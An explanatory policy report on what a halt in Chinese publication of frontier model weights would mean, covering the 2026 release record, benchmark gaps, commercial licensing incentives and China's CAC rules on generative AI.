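# What it would mean if Chinese AI developers stopped publishing frontier model weights

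## Open weights and what Chinese developers have held back so far

Since early 2025, Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their strongest AI models. Weights are the numbers that make a trained model work. Once weights are published, anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run the model without asking its developer. The leading American companies mostly keep their best weights on private servers and sell access. A general halt to the Chinese releases would change what businesses, researchers and governments elsewhere can obtain, and officials in Washington would try to interpret it.

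As of December 2026, Chinese developers have not generally stopped publishing frontier model weights. But several companies held back particular models during the year, and one of them, Alibaba, reversed itself twice. This record is short and somewhat inconsistent, but any interpretation of a future halt has to start from it.

### What a download gives that an online service does not

A large language model is an enormous collection of numbers, called weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that an algorithm adjusts the weights during training until the model can predict text well, and that they encode much of what the model has learned. Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fit on an external hard drive. But running the model takes servers full of specialised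 chips, so many users rent an open model from a hosting company. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day by August.

The alternative to open weights is access through an application programming interface (API), where the customer sends text to the developer's servers over the internet and gets text back. The developer can log the request, refuse it, raise the price, retire the model or cut the customer off. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* recounts that in the summer of 2026 the American company Anthropic cut international access to its Fable 5 model, and the Chinese company Z.ai released a large open model the next day.

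Someone who holds the weights faces none of those controls. A hospital or a bank can run the model on its own machines without sending its data out. A programmer can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples, and can remove its refusals the same way. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) describes a model for Southeast Asian languages that Singapore's national AI programme built on Alibaba's Qwen, and a factory model that the display manufacturer BOE built on Chinese open weights. American firms also build on Chinese models. The coding start-up Cursor disclosed in March 2026 that it had built its Composer 2 model partly on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

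Open-weight releases include less than open-source ones, although news reports use the two terms interchangeably. According to Lv (2026), in *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*, a fully open-source model usually comes with its training data, its complete code and an account of the training process. Almost none of the models discussed here meet that standard. The Chinese term for "open source" covers weights, data sets, developer tools and even chip designs, so a Chinese official who praises open source has not necessarily promised the release of weights for a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest general capability reached anywhere at the time.

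A developer cannot take back weights it has published, as Constantin (2026) notes of Moonshot's latest model in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. If a company deletes its files from Hugging Face, a site that hosts many open models, every earlier download survives, along with whatever people have built from it. According to China's industry ministry, users have downloaded Chinese open models more than 10 billion times.

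Published weights cannot be withdrawn, so a halt would cut off only future models. The existing ones would lose value gradually as newer models surpassed them. A company that withholds a model can still publish it later, so any company unsure about a model has a reason to wait, whatever the source of the doubt. A closed launch may therefore mean only that the company has postponed its decision.

### Forms of withholding

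Withholding here means not publishing the weights of an existing model. It takes several forms, and an outside observer would learn much more from some than from others.

Delay is the most common form of holding back and usually the least informative. Chinese developers now tend to sell a new model through their own service briefly before publishing its weights. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. Zhang's *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers* (2026) reported at the time that Alibaba had put Qwen3.8-Max on its API on 3 August and promised the weights for the following week; they appeared on 13 August. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced on 23 October that the model's weights would follow by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on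 5 November that they were out. The ordinary gap is therefore ten days to two weeks, with the timing announced in advance. A much longer delay, or one with no announced date, would depart from this practice.

A company may also keep its flagship closed and publish smaller models, as OpenAI and Google do. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, also publishes some models but keeps its flagship image and video generators closed. This lets a company keep its following among programmers while selling the product that customers will pay most for. It also means that the number of Chinese open releases could hold steady or rise even if the strongest models were no longer among them.

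A restrictive licence is a borderline case because the files are public and the developer withholds only permission for certain uses. Such terms bind companies that worry about lawsuits but do little to stop a foreign intelligence service or a criminal. Some of the main Chinese releases of 2026 had very loose terms. A reader of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, noted in the spring that DeepSeek released V4 under the Apache 2.0 licence and Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 under the MIT licence. Both are standard software licences that allow nearly any use.

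A developer can easily block only foreign users from an online service, but doing the same with downloadable weights is nearly impossible. Alibaba can already distinguish Chinese from overseas customers of its API, since it charges them on separate price lists. A file that anyone in China can download will be abroad within hours. To keep a model from foreigners but available to Chinese industry, a state would have to end public release of the weights and rely on hosted access or private copies for approved firms. Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials had met privately with AI companies to discuss restricting foreign access to frontier models. If officials went ahead, outside observers would see much the same effect on weights as from any other closure.

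The last form of holding back is not disclosing that a model exists. The public record cannot contain such a case, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that there are none. Moonshot has disclosed a case close to this. Before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. In its own test of exploiting real software flaws, the published model solved 81% of the tasks, and a version trained without the removals solved 90.5%. Nobody outside Moonshot can download the stronger version, which may no longer exist, and the public knows about it only because the company reported its score.

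### From DeepSeek R1 to December 2026

The American company Meta did much to popularise open-weight language models with Llama in 2023. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, whose performance startled investors and which was cheap enough for others to copy. R1 had limited practical use, and Cloutier and colleagues even claim that nobody did economically valuable work with it. But it set off a year in which one Chinese company after another published its models, and more people came to build variants of Alibaba's Qwen models than of any other family.

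The first serious doubts arose in the spring of 2026. In April, Alibaba released its third proprietary model, by the count of Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist writing in the Taipei Times. ChinaTalk pointed out that month that some other Chinese labs had begun to withhold their newest weights.

Accounts differ on which models Alibaba closed. The Strategist, writing in July, named Qwen 3.7 as the proprietary model and contrasted it with earlier versions whose weights Alibaba had released. Other accounts put the change one version earlier, at Qwen 3.6. Much of the confusion comes from the word "flagship". Alibaba sells its largest models under the name Max, and Lv reported that Qwen3.8-Max, in August, was the first of these whose weights the company had ever published. Every earlier Max model was therefore closed, including any in the 3.6 or 3.7 generation. The change in the spring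 was that all of Alibaba's newest leading releases fell into a category it had long kept closed.

Alibaba first opened a Max model in August, so the common description of that release as a "return" to openness is true of its leading models only in a looser sense. When Alibaba closed its next Max model in November, it went back to its normal practice.

In the spring, most observers attributed the closures to financial pressure. ChinaTalk concluded that the labs could not keep giving away models that were expensive to train. Thorbecke largely agreed about the pressure, but she expected a mix of open and closed releases, thought the labs were unlikely to abandon open weights entirely, and considered DeepSeek's next model the real test. She also mentioned a fear that open release might be becoming too dangerous, which arose after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April because of its hacking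 ability. One ChinaTalk reader called the closures the first blip in a slow transition that would take years. Another wrote, about two weeks after the original post, that events had already contradicted it, because DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 and a preview of Tencent's Hunyuan 3 had all come out with open weights.

DeepSeek had thus passed Thorbecke's test, and Chinese developers continued to open their models over the summer. Moonshot released K3 on 27 July with a technical report and key parts of its training software. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, called it the largest open-weight model in the world. On 19 July, just after Xi Jinping had praised "open source and openness" at a conference in Shanghai, Alibaba promised to open Qwen 3.8. It did so on 13 August, the same day DeepSeek launched the official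 version of V4 Pro. By then, the April closures had not turned into a general retreat from openness.

On 16 November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without publishing its weights. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports that the model is available through the company's cloud API and a few of its own apps. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) adds that Alibaba promised smaller open versions soon. One week later Z.ai launched GLM-5.4, at first only to subscribers of its coding service, and said it would open the weights "after completing necessary safety hardening". The programmer Willison (2026) quoted this statement in *GLM-5.4* and noted that the model was not yet open. Europa Press' *La firma china Z.ai lanza su nuevo modelo GLM-5.4* (2026) described the model in its headline as having "closed weights". Both descriptions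 were accurate that day, but only Willison's suggests that the weights might follow. On 5 December GLM-5.4 was twelve days old, still within the time Moonshot took to open K3.1 Pro, although Z.ai had set a condition for release instead of naming a date as Moonshot had.

Chinese state media have not treated this as a change of direction. Xinhua's *模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), a review of November's AI news, praised Qwen4-Max for its efficiency and GLM-5.4 for its new abilities, and reported how popular Chinese open models had become abroad. It did not mention that neither new model had open weights.

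The position at the start of December 2026 is mixed:

| Developer | Leading recent model | Launch in 2026 | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | Open since early November |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro (official version) | 13 August | Open |
| MiniMax | H3, a video generator | 3 August | Open from launch |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | 16 November | Closed; smaller Qwen4 models promised |
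| Z.ai | GLM-5.4 | 23 November | Closed at launch; promised, without a date |
| ByteDance | Image and video flagships | Various | Closed |

Qwen4-Max is not clearly the best Chinese model. A post on the Korean PyTorch user forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), found Qwen4-Max first on four of the 16 benchmarks in Alibaba's own announcement, with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 ahead on the rest. The strongest Chinese model that anyone can download is thus about as good as Alibaba's strongest closed model. For foreign users, Alibaba's closure removed one option among several. They would lose much more if Moonshot closed its next model, which is a reason to watch Moonshot and DeepSeek more closely than Alibaba.

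### How far the open Chinese models trail

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail the American frontier shrank during 2026. In April, Thorbecke put the gap at about six months. In September, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* covered a Mozilla report that put it at four. The newest figure comes from EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), which reported on 4 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach a level set by a closed American model. Three to four months is a reasonable current estimate for general ability.

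The gap varies much more when it is measured in test points. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis gave the model a score of 55 at its launch in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which tied at 53. Six weeks later, EconoTimes reported that K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the firm's index. American companies had launched new models in the meantime, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and a revision of the index could also have affected the gap. An official would have seen near parity in late October and a clear American lead in December, even though the Chinese model had not changed.

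The companies' own figures are even less consistent. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Moonshot reported 65.7% for K3.1 Pro and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. Charts that Alibaba published three weeks later put K3.1 Pro at 67.2% and Opus 5.5 at 59.6%. The two companies' scores for Opus differ by almost seven points, far more than the 0.7-point gap Moonshot reported between the two models. Cloutier and colleagues also warn that every benchmark reflects the period in which it was written, so one fixed set of tests is a poor measure of a gap over several years.

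The lag also differs by subject, and it was wide in hacking, the ability that worries governments most. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on cyberattack tasks in a British and American study from July, while top American models averaged 76.2%. That result is probably out of date. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of tasks and K3.1 Pro, which is three months newer, solved 81%. Scores from the two tests can't be compared directly, but the rise on Moonshot's test came after the company had cut hacking material from the training data. Moonshot still ranks K3.1 Pro behind the best closed models.

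All of these comparisons cover models that outsiders can test, but companies in both countries also have private ones. The gap between the best private models could be wider than the three or four months measured between public models. A Chinese laboratory could also have caught up in secret, although nothing in the record so far suggests that one has.

### The question a halt would raise

Suppose that in 2027 Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai each launched a new model without publishing its weights. They might give no reason, or give one that nobody could check. A US official would have to decide whether the change revealed something about Chinese capabilities or intentions, and whether the United States should change its own policy on open models. In 2026, commentators tended to choose whichever explanation was in the news. In April they attributed the closures mostly to costs. By July,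 after the Reuters report and with Mythos attracting wide attention, they were bringing up the same Alibaba closure in discussions of national security.

Five explanations deserve separate treatment, though they can overlap and different companies may have different motives.

- The companies may want revenue that they lose when other firms can host their models for nothing.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and public AI services, may have made publication risky or forbidden it.
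- The state may have come to see the strongest models as national technology and put them under export control, an area in which the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) proposed new rules in October 2026.
- The armed forces or the intelligence services may want to use a model's abilities without letting rivals have or study them.
- A developer or the government may have judged a model too dangerous to release in a form that nobody can recall.

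## Withholding to earn revenue

A company may stop publishing weights because it wants to be paid for its models. Training a leading model is expensive, and once its weights are published, anyone with enough servers can compete with its developer by selling it. This is enough to explain the decision without a secret order or an alarming discovery. Beijing also seems willing to allow it. In a statement from the Shanghai AI conference in July, the chair asked governments to "respect enterprise's independent choices", which The Strategist took to mean that a company may close its models to avoid bankruptcy.

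In May 2026, technicians at Moonshot told a visitor writing for The Strategist that the research team favoured open release because of what it allowed them to build, while the marketing team wanted the stronger revenue of closed models. This is one visitor's account of what unnamed employees said, but it suggests that some staff wanted closed models for commercial reasons even at the company that went on to publish the strongest open models of the year.

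### What a company gains by publishing

Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and, according to the newsletter Interconnected, attracted so little interest that the company decided to open later generations. Almost nobody in the United States had heard of Moonshot until programmers found those later models good and cheap for coding. In July, Kimi K3 reached the front page of the New York Times. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the attention DeepSeek received in 2025 showed other Chinese start-ups how much an open release can help them find investors and staff.

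So far investors have mattered more to Moonshot than customers. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) reports that its annual recurring revenue, a year's sales at the current rate, passed $100 million in March. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026) gives $200 million for April and $300 million for June. In May, the company raised more than $2 billion, over six times the June figure. A funding round that might have valued it at a little over $30 billion in July valued it at $50 billion by September, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). K3's quality probably explains much of that rise, and a closed K3 would have impressed investors too. Still, Moonshot can raise billions on its reputation, so it can afford to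 let other firms earn millions from its models.

Publishing also helps a company that is short of chips. Chinese start-ups have too few to both train models and serve customers, and Moonshot had to pause new sign-ups when K3 launched. Once the weights were out, other companies could meet the demand. *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, counted at least ten firms selling access to K3, including Together AI, Fireworks and DigitalOcean. Many of them run the model on their own hardware, so they bear the computing cost.

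Some foreign customers prefer weights because they won't send sensitive data to a Chinese company. Without weights to offer, a Chinese developer would have to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic mostly on price. Chinese models already do well among price-conscious programmers. At one point in mid-July, six of the top ten models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, were Chinese (Fortune, 2026). Larger businesses are harder to win. A month later, Fortune (2026) reported that new corporate buyers were still choosing the established American labs. But it also reported that Harvey, a legal software company that had previously customised closed American models, had built its new Tenet model on K3.

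### What publishing costs

Harvey is a prominent user of K3 but may not pay Moonshot for it. K3's licence generally lets a company build the model into a finished product without paying, however much the product earns.

Moonshot probably loses more to rival hosts. 凤凰网's *Kimi也要“入关”了？* (2026) describes a multi-year agreement worth $240 million, under which IBM and Together AI will build computing clusters for running AI models on IBM's cloud. Together's catalogue includes models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The agreement also covers other models, so the share attributable to Chinese models is unknown. Still, a host can build a large business partly on models it did not pay to train.

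Developers lose less revenue than one might expect to customers who run the largest models themselves. Outlook Business reported that analysts expected few users to run K3 on their own machines because of the cost. The Hugging Face page for Alibaba's largest open model has shown as few as 978 downloads in a month. Most users of such a model have to buy access, and the developer may lose revenue because they can buy it from another company.

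An example with invented numbers shows how publishing a model's weights can earn a developer more than withholding them. Suppose an unknown start-up spends $20 million training its first good model and keeps 40% of its sales after paying for servers. If it withholds the weights, customers buy $30 million of access a year and the start-up keeps $12 million. If it publishes them, the publicity raises total sales to $150 million a year. Other hosts make two-thirds of those sales, but the start-up makes the remaining $50 million and keeps $20 million, enough to cover the cost of training.

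Some years later, the start-up is famous, and its newest model, which cost $180 million to train, is near the frontier. Customers would now look for the model even if it were closed, so publishing the weights attracts fewer new customers. Total sales would be $500 million if the model were closed and $600 million if it were open, but other hosts would again make two-thirds of the open sales.

| Choice for the later model (invented figures, $ million a year) | Own sales | Other hosts' sales | Royalty | Kept before training costs |
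|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, with enough servers | 500 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Closed, with servers for only $200 million of sales | 200 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Open, no royalty | 200 | 400 | 0 | 80 |
| Open, with a 30% royalty from hosts | 200 | 400 | 120 | 200 |

If the company has enough servers, closing the model turns a $100 million loss after training costs into a $20 million profit. The higher training bill makes the income lost to other hosts much harder to do without, especially if investors become less generous. It does not by itself make closing more profitable, because the company pays it either way.

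A start-up short of servers gains nothing by withholding its weights, since it can't serve the extra customers. Chip shortages therefore favour open release, and a company that obtained many more chips would have a stronger commercial reason to withhold. The royalty in the last row brings in as much as withholding does, but only if every host pays it. Hosts that had been keeping 40% of their sales would keep 10%, so they would bargain hard, raise prices or switch to a royalty-free model.

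### Alibaba and the start-ups

Alibaba is closest to the first row of the table. It had 36% of China's cloud infrastructure market in the third quarter of 2025, according to figures reported by SpaceDaily, and its AI revenue had grown at triple-digit rates for nine consecutive quarters. AI Central reports that the company wants $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years and has pledged $53 billion for AI infrastructure over three years. In March it launched Wukong, an AI agent platform for businesses that connects to its DingTalk office software and gives customers access to the closed Qwen3.6-Plus. A customer who comes to Alibaba for a closed model may also buy storage, software and computing. If the same customer runs Qwen on another company's cloud, Alibaba loses those sales too. For much the same reason, Webster considers business motives the most likely explanation for the spring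 closure.

Alibaba can also profit when other companies release open models. Radio Seoul's *Bloomberg* (2026) relays a report that Moonshot developed K3 on Alibaba's infrastructure, with about 20,000 Nvidia chips. Alibaba is also a major investor in Moonshot, so its stake gains value when an open Kimi model succeeds, whether or not Alibaba publishes its own best model.

The start-ups have no comparable cloud business, and they have handled the problem differently. The blog Own Your Mind (2026) noted that in April Moonshot raised its prices and DeepSeek cut its own, though both published their new models. A ChinaTalk reader said Moonshot raised prices by 58% in the week it released K2.6, and described the strategy as open weights for distribution and paid hosting for profit. MiniMax placed tighter restrictions on its M2.7 model. According to BestHub, the licence allows free use only for non-commercial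 purposes and requires written permission for everything else, including selling products that use modified versions.

Outsiders can judge the financial pressure on these companies only roughly. Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January, so they have to publish accounts, and an analyst could check whether either company stopped publishing weights after heavy losses or a jump in training costs. By September the stock market valued Z.ai at $66 billion, and DeepSeek was worth about $74 billion. The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* covers Moonshot's application to list, but the confidential filing did not make the company's losses or training costs public, and the recurring-revenue figures came from people familiar with the company.

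Moonshot's recurring revenue tripled between March and June while it was publishing its leading models. This weakens one simple version of the commercial argument, that a company cannot build a paying business on open models. Moonshot has not released enough information to show whether that growth came close to covering the cost of training K3.

### Publishing the weights and charging the hosts

In the summer of 2026, Moonshot and Alibaba published the weights of their largest models but required big commercial hosts to negotiate separate agreements.

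Moonshot had moved in this direction gradually. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, compares the new licence with K2's July 2025 licence, which required only that very large commercial users display the model's name. The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* keeps that rule and adds one for "Model as a Service" businesses, which give outsiders access to the model and real control over its inputs, parameters or training data. If such a business and its affiliates have taken in more than $20 million over any twelve consecutive months, it must reach an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. All revenue counts towards the $20 million, even if it is unrelated to K3. Interconnected points out that almost every cloud platform reselling models is already over the limit.

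The licence doesn't mention a percentage, but Reuters reported in August that Moonshot was seeking a revenue share of up to 30% from large commercial customers. China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026) summarises a later Reuters report on early talks about similar terms with the three biggest American cloud companies. The two sides hadn't yet agreed on which revenue to count, what usage data Moonshot would see or how to audit the number of tokens sold. Some smaller platforms had already signed, including the Chinese IT company Chinasoft, which announced its agreement in July without giving the terms.

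Alibaba's licence for Qwen3.8-Max sets a higher threshold but covers more kinds of business. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that hosts and coding assistants with annual revenue above $50 million need a separate licence. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026) describes the second group as "AI work assistants". Alibaba sells such products itself. A company like Cursor, which built its coding model on an earlier Kimi model, would need Alibaba's permission to build one on Qwen3.8-Max once its annual revenue passed $50 million.

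| Model | Who needs a separate agreement | Revenue threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Nobody; large users must display the name | None |
| Kimi K3 | Hosts | $20 million in 12 months |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Hosts and AI work assistants | $50 million in 12 months |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Hosts and AI work assistants | None: applies at any size |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Nobody | None |

The two smaller Qwen models in the table have very different terms. The 27-billion-parameter model can run on a laptop in compressed form, so Alibaba would struggle to identify its users, let alone charge them, and the model serves as advertising. The large model's licence exempts internal use and applies only to two kinds of business, so eWeek overstates its reach when it argues that any successful business that starts with the small model will eventually have to pay for the large one. The other small model, Flash-Next,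 previews the design of the next Qwen generation. Its licence, published by Alibaba's Qwen team, requires commercial hosts of every size to ask permission.

Alibaba also held back part of Qwen3.8-Max. Qwen says on the download page that the public version handles only text, while the paid version also processes images and comes with official built-in tools. So a company can publish weights and still give customers a reason to buy from it.

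But charging hosts creates new risks. The Next Web's *Qwen4’s architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (2026) warns that Flash-Next's licence may not qualify for the European Union AI Act's exemption for open-source models. In July, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was considering putting Moonshot on a trade blacklist. As Interconnected explains, the US government might have trouble in court if it tried to stop Americans using a file they had downloaded without a contract. It could much more easily forbid an American host to sign a revenue-sharing agreement with a Chinese company.

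Such a ban would end Moonshot's royalties from American hosts, but Moonshot would still have to pay for training. It might then stop publishing weights for an ordinary commercial reason that US policy had created. An official who saw only the halt could easily assume Beijing had ordered it.

### Whether one open rival keeps the others open

The main objection to the commercial explanation is that no company can profitably close its model while a rival gives away an equally good one. If Moonshot closed its next model and DeepSeek did not, the hosts now selling Kimi could move to DeepSeek within days, and most of the programmers would follow. Royalties face the same difficulty, because a host can avoid paying them by switching to DeepSeek V4, whose licence requires none. Park (2026), in *Alibaba Pioneers Revenue Share on Open-Weight Models*, described Alibaba's plan as a test of whether the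 developer of an open model can collect royalties.

Events in the summer fit this argument well. While Alibaba kept its best models closed, Moonshot and Z.ai took turns leading among open models. Within days of K3's debut, Alibaba announced an open Qwen3.8, which The Decoder thought was probably aimed in part at K3's momentum. The Strategist credited Xi's call for openness, but a political request would not explain why Alibaba added a charge for large hosts and left out image input. Falling prices also suggest strong competition. K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens when its weights came out in July. By Willison's account, the stronger K3.1 Pro launched in October at $2 and $10.

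In November, Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max even though Moonshot had published those of the equally strong K3.1 Pro less than two weeks earlier. Competition evidently puts less pressure to publish on a cloud company, which can sell a closed model to its existing customers, than on a start-up that depends on other companies' servers to reach users.

Each company that stops publishing weights leaves more hosts and programmers looking for an open model, so the last open developer would receive nearly all the attention and could ask hosts for a larger royalty. This makes staying open more attractive when others close. Business reasons can therefore easily explain closures at one or two companies, or a gradual move toward closure over a year or more. They explain a sudden halt at all four leading developers much less well, unless something hurt all four companies' finances at once,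 such as a collapse in investment or an American ban on paying Chinese developers. The companies could also agree to close together, but each would then be tempted to break the agreement.

### What a commercial halt would look like

If companies were closing their models to earn revenue, they would keep selling access abroad unless sanctions or some other outside rule stopped them, because much of the revenue they hope to gain would come from foreign customers. Alibaba's launch of Qwen4-Max fits this pattern so far, since the company sells the model through its cloud.

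Older and smaller models would stay public because they cost little to leave online and attract programmers who may later pay for something better. Alibaba promised smaller open versions of Qwen4 when it closed the largest one. If a company deleted old weights or stopped publishing small models, it would lose this free advertising, so a desire for revenue would not explain the decision.

When each company stopped publishing weights would depend on its finances. A developer might withhold its best model's weights after listing on the stock market, after securing enough chips to serve its customers, or after hosts refused to pay royalties. Outsiders would probably first see higher prices, stricter licences or features reserved for paying customers, because a company that wants revenue has reason to try these before giving up the benefits of open release. Moonshot and Alibaba have taken some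 of these steps. DeepSeek had taken none by the summer, so if it abruptly stopped publishing weights, the decision would be harder to attribute to money than the same decision at Alibaba.

Commercial closures should also be easy to reverse. Alibaba's two reversals in 2026 look like a company trying different ways to sell its models. The November decision is the hardest to explain because Alibaba has not disclosed what it earned from Qwen3.8-Max licences. Outsiders can't tell whether the royalties disappointed it or it had always meant the August release to be an exception.

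## Withholding under pressure from the Cyberspace Administration

A company that would gain from publishing its weights may still withhold them because a regulator objects. The CAC is the obvious candidate, since its officials test chatbots before they open to the mainland public and can order a company to suspend one. But its binding rules cover services, and it is unclear whether a file of weights counts as one. To stop a release, the CAC would have to issue a new rule, interpret an existing one more broadly or privately ask the company not to publish.

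### What the 2023 rules cover

China's main binding rules on generative AI are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The CAC issued them jointly with six other bodies, including the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator, and they took effect on 15 August 2023. Under Article 2, they apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide services to the public in mainland China. Companies that develop or use a model without offering it to that public are exempt, so a laboratory can train and test a model, and a bank can use one internally, without asking the CAC. A service sold only to users outside mainland China is also exempt.

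A company that serves the mainland public must use lawfully obtained training data. It is legally responsible for the model's answers as a producer of online content, and those answers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and must not incite subversion or separatism. If the model produces something illegal, the company must stop the output, correct the model and report it to the authorities. It must also act against customers who use the service to break the law, if necessary by cutting them off. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from and how workers labelled it.

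Some providers must also carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. According to the Library of Congress (2023), the April 2023 draft would have required an assessment of every public service. The final Article 17 covers only services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Morrison Foerster, a law firm, traces that test to 2018 rules on forums, blogs and chat rooms. The narrower wording seems to have exempted few products. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, which drew on 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers, found that the test generally covered every public chatbot and image generator, including those offered through an API.

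Lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners describe a "dual filing" requirement, under which a company files its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative AI service with the provincial office (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026, in *Cybersecurity 2026*). The algorithm filing is largely a formality, but for the service filing officials test the model directly, over several rounds. ChinaTalk found these procedures "poorly formalized and constantly changing", and little about the tests appeared in published rules. According to CAC figures reported by MLex, a regulatory news service, 748 services completed the national filing between April 2024 and the end of 2025. Another 435 applications went through a simpler registration, mainly for products that run an already filed model unchanged.

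### Whether publishing weights is a service

The Interim Measures do not mention weights. Article 22 defines a provider as anyone who offers generative AI services, including through "programmable interfaces and other means". Weights generate nothing until someone runs them, so the more natural reading is that uploading them does not count as offering a service. But "other means" is vague, and the CAC could interpret it to include uploading weights.

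Most of the duties would make little sense for a downloaded model, because its developer can't block an illegal answer on somebody else's computer or cut off a user it doesn't know about. They are easier to apply to whoever runs the model for the public. *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*, a handbook from the consultancy AppInChina, says a company will probably need the full filing if it deploys an open model independently for public use or alters the weights. Chinese courts may be taking a similar approach to liability. Just Security, an American legal website, discusses an infringement case in which the court's reasoning suggested that a neutral technology provider can become a contributor to the infringement by modifying and commercialising an open model.

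| What a company does | Position under the Interim Measures |
|---|---|
| Trains or uses a model internally | Exempt |
| Sells access only outside mainland China | Outside the scope |
| Offers a chatbot or API to the mainland public | Full duties; filing and assessment in most cases |
| Runs another developer's open model for the mainland public | Full duties fall on the company running it |
| Publishes weights and offers no service | Not mentioned; probably outside the scope |

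Few leading developers are in the last row. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai also run services in China, so they need to stay on good terms with the CAC regardless of the law on weights. An official who disliked a planned weight release could prolong testing of the company's next chatbot until the company cancelled the release.

Delay or suspension would hurt these companies far more than a fine. The Interim Measures leave most penalties to other statutes, including the Cybersecurity Law, whose amended version took effect on 1 January 2026. The Library of Congress' *China* (2026) explains that, for security failures with grave consequences such as a large data leak, the amendment raised the maximum fine for ordinary network operators from 100,000 yuan to 2 million (about $286,000). That is a small sum for a company like Moonshot, which can raise billions from investors.

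The amendment also gave the law its first article on AI. Some legislators, local governments and members of the public had asked for one, according to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*. Article 20 commits the state to support AI research, training data and computing power, and to strengthen safety supervision. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that the article creates no detailed duties for companies, though it gives regulators a statutory basis for later rules. Article 20 does not restrict the publication of weights.

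### Guidance on open models

Chinese officials have discussed open models mostly in guidance. In September 2025, TC260, the standards committee that works under the CAC, and the national computer emergency centre released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. One risk is that a flaw in an open model will spread to all the products built on it. Another is that criminals will find it easier to train "malicious models". The only remedy the framework offered for either risk was better assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. The framework did not ask developers to keep their weights private.

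TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, again under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) mostly covers newer concerns, such as automated cyberattacks and AI systems that improve themselves. In an interview carried by 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer said the new version also set out prohibited conduct in downloading and using open models. As described, these prohibitions apply more to users than to a developer's decision to publish. The guest, legal scholar Wen Yuheng, said the framework is not mandatory law but regulators can use it as a yardstick when supervising companies.

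Guidance like this can quickly become rules. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard on the safety of generative AI services, took effect in November 2025. It is formally only a recommended standard, but according to Legal 500, regulators widely refer to such standards when judging whether a company has complied with the law.

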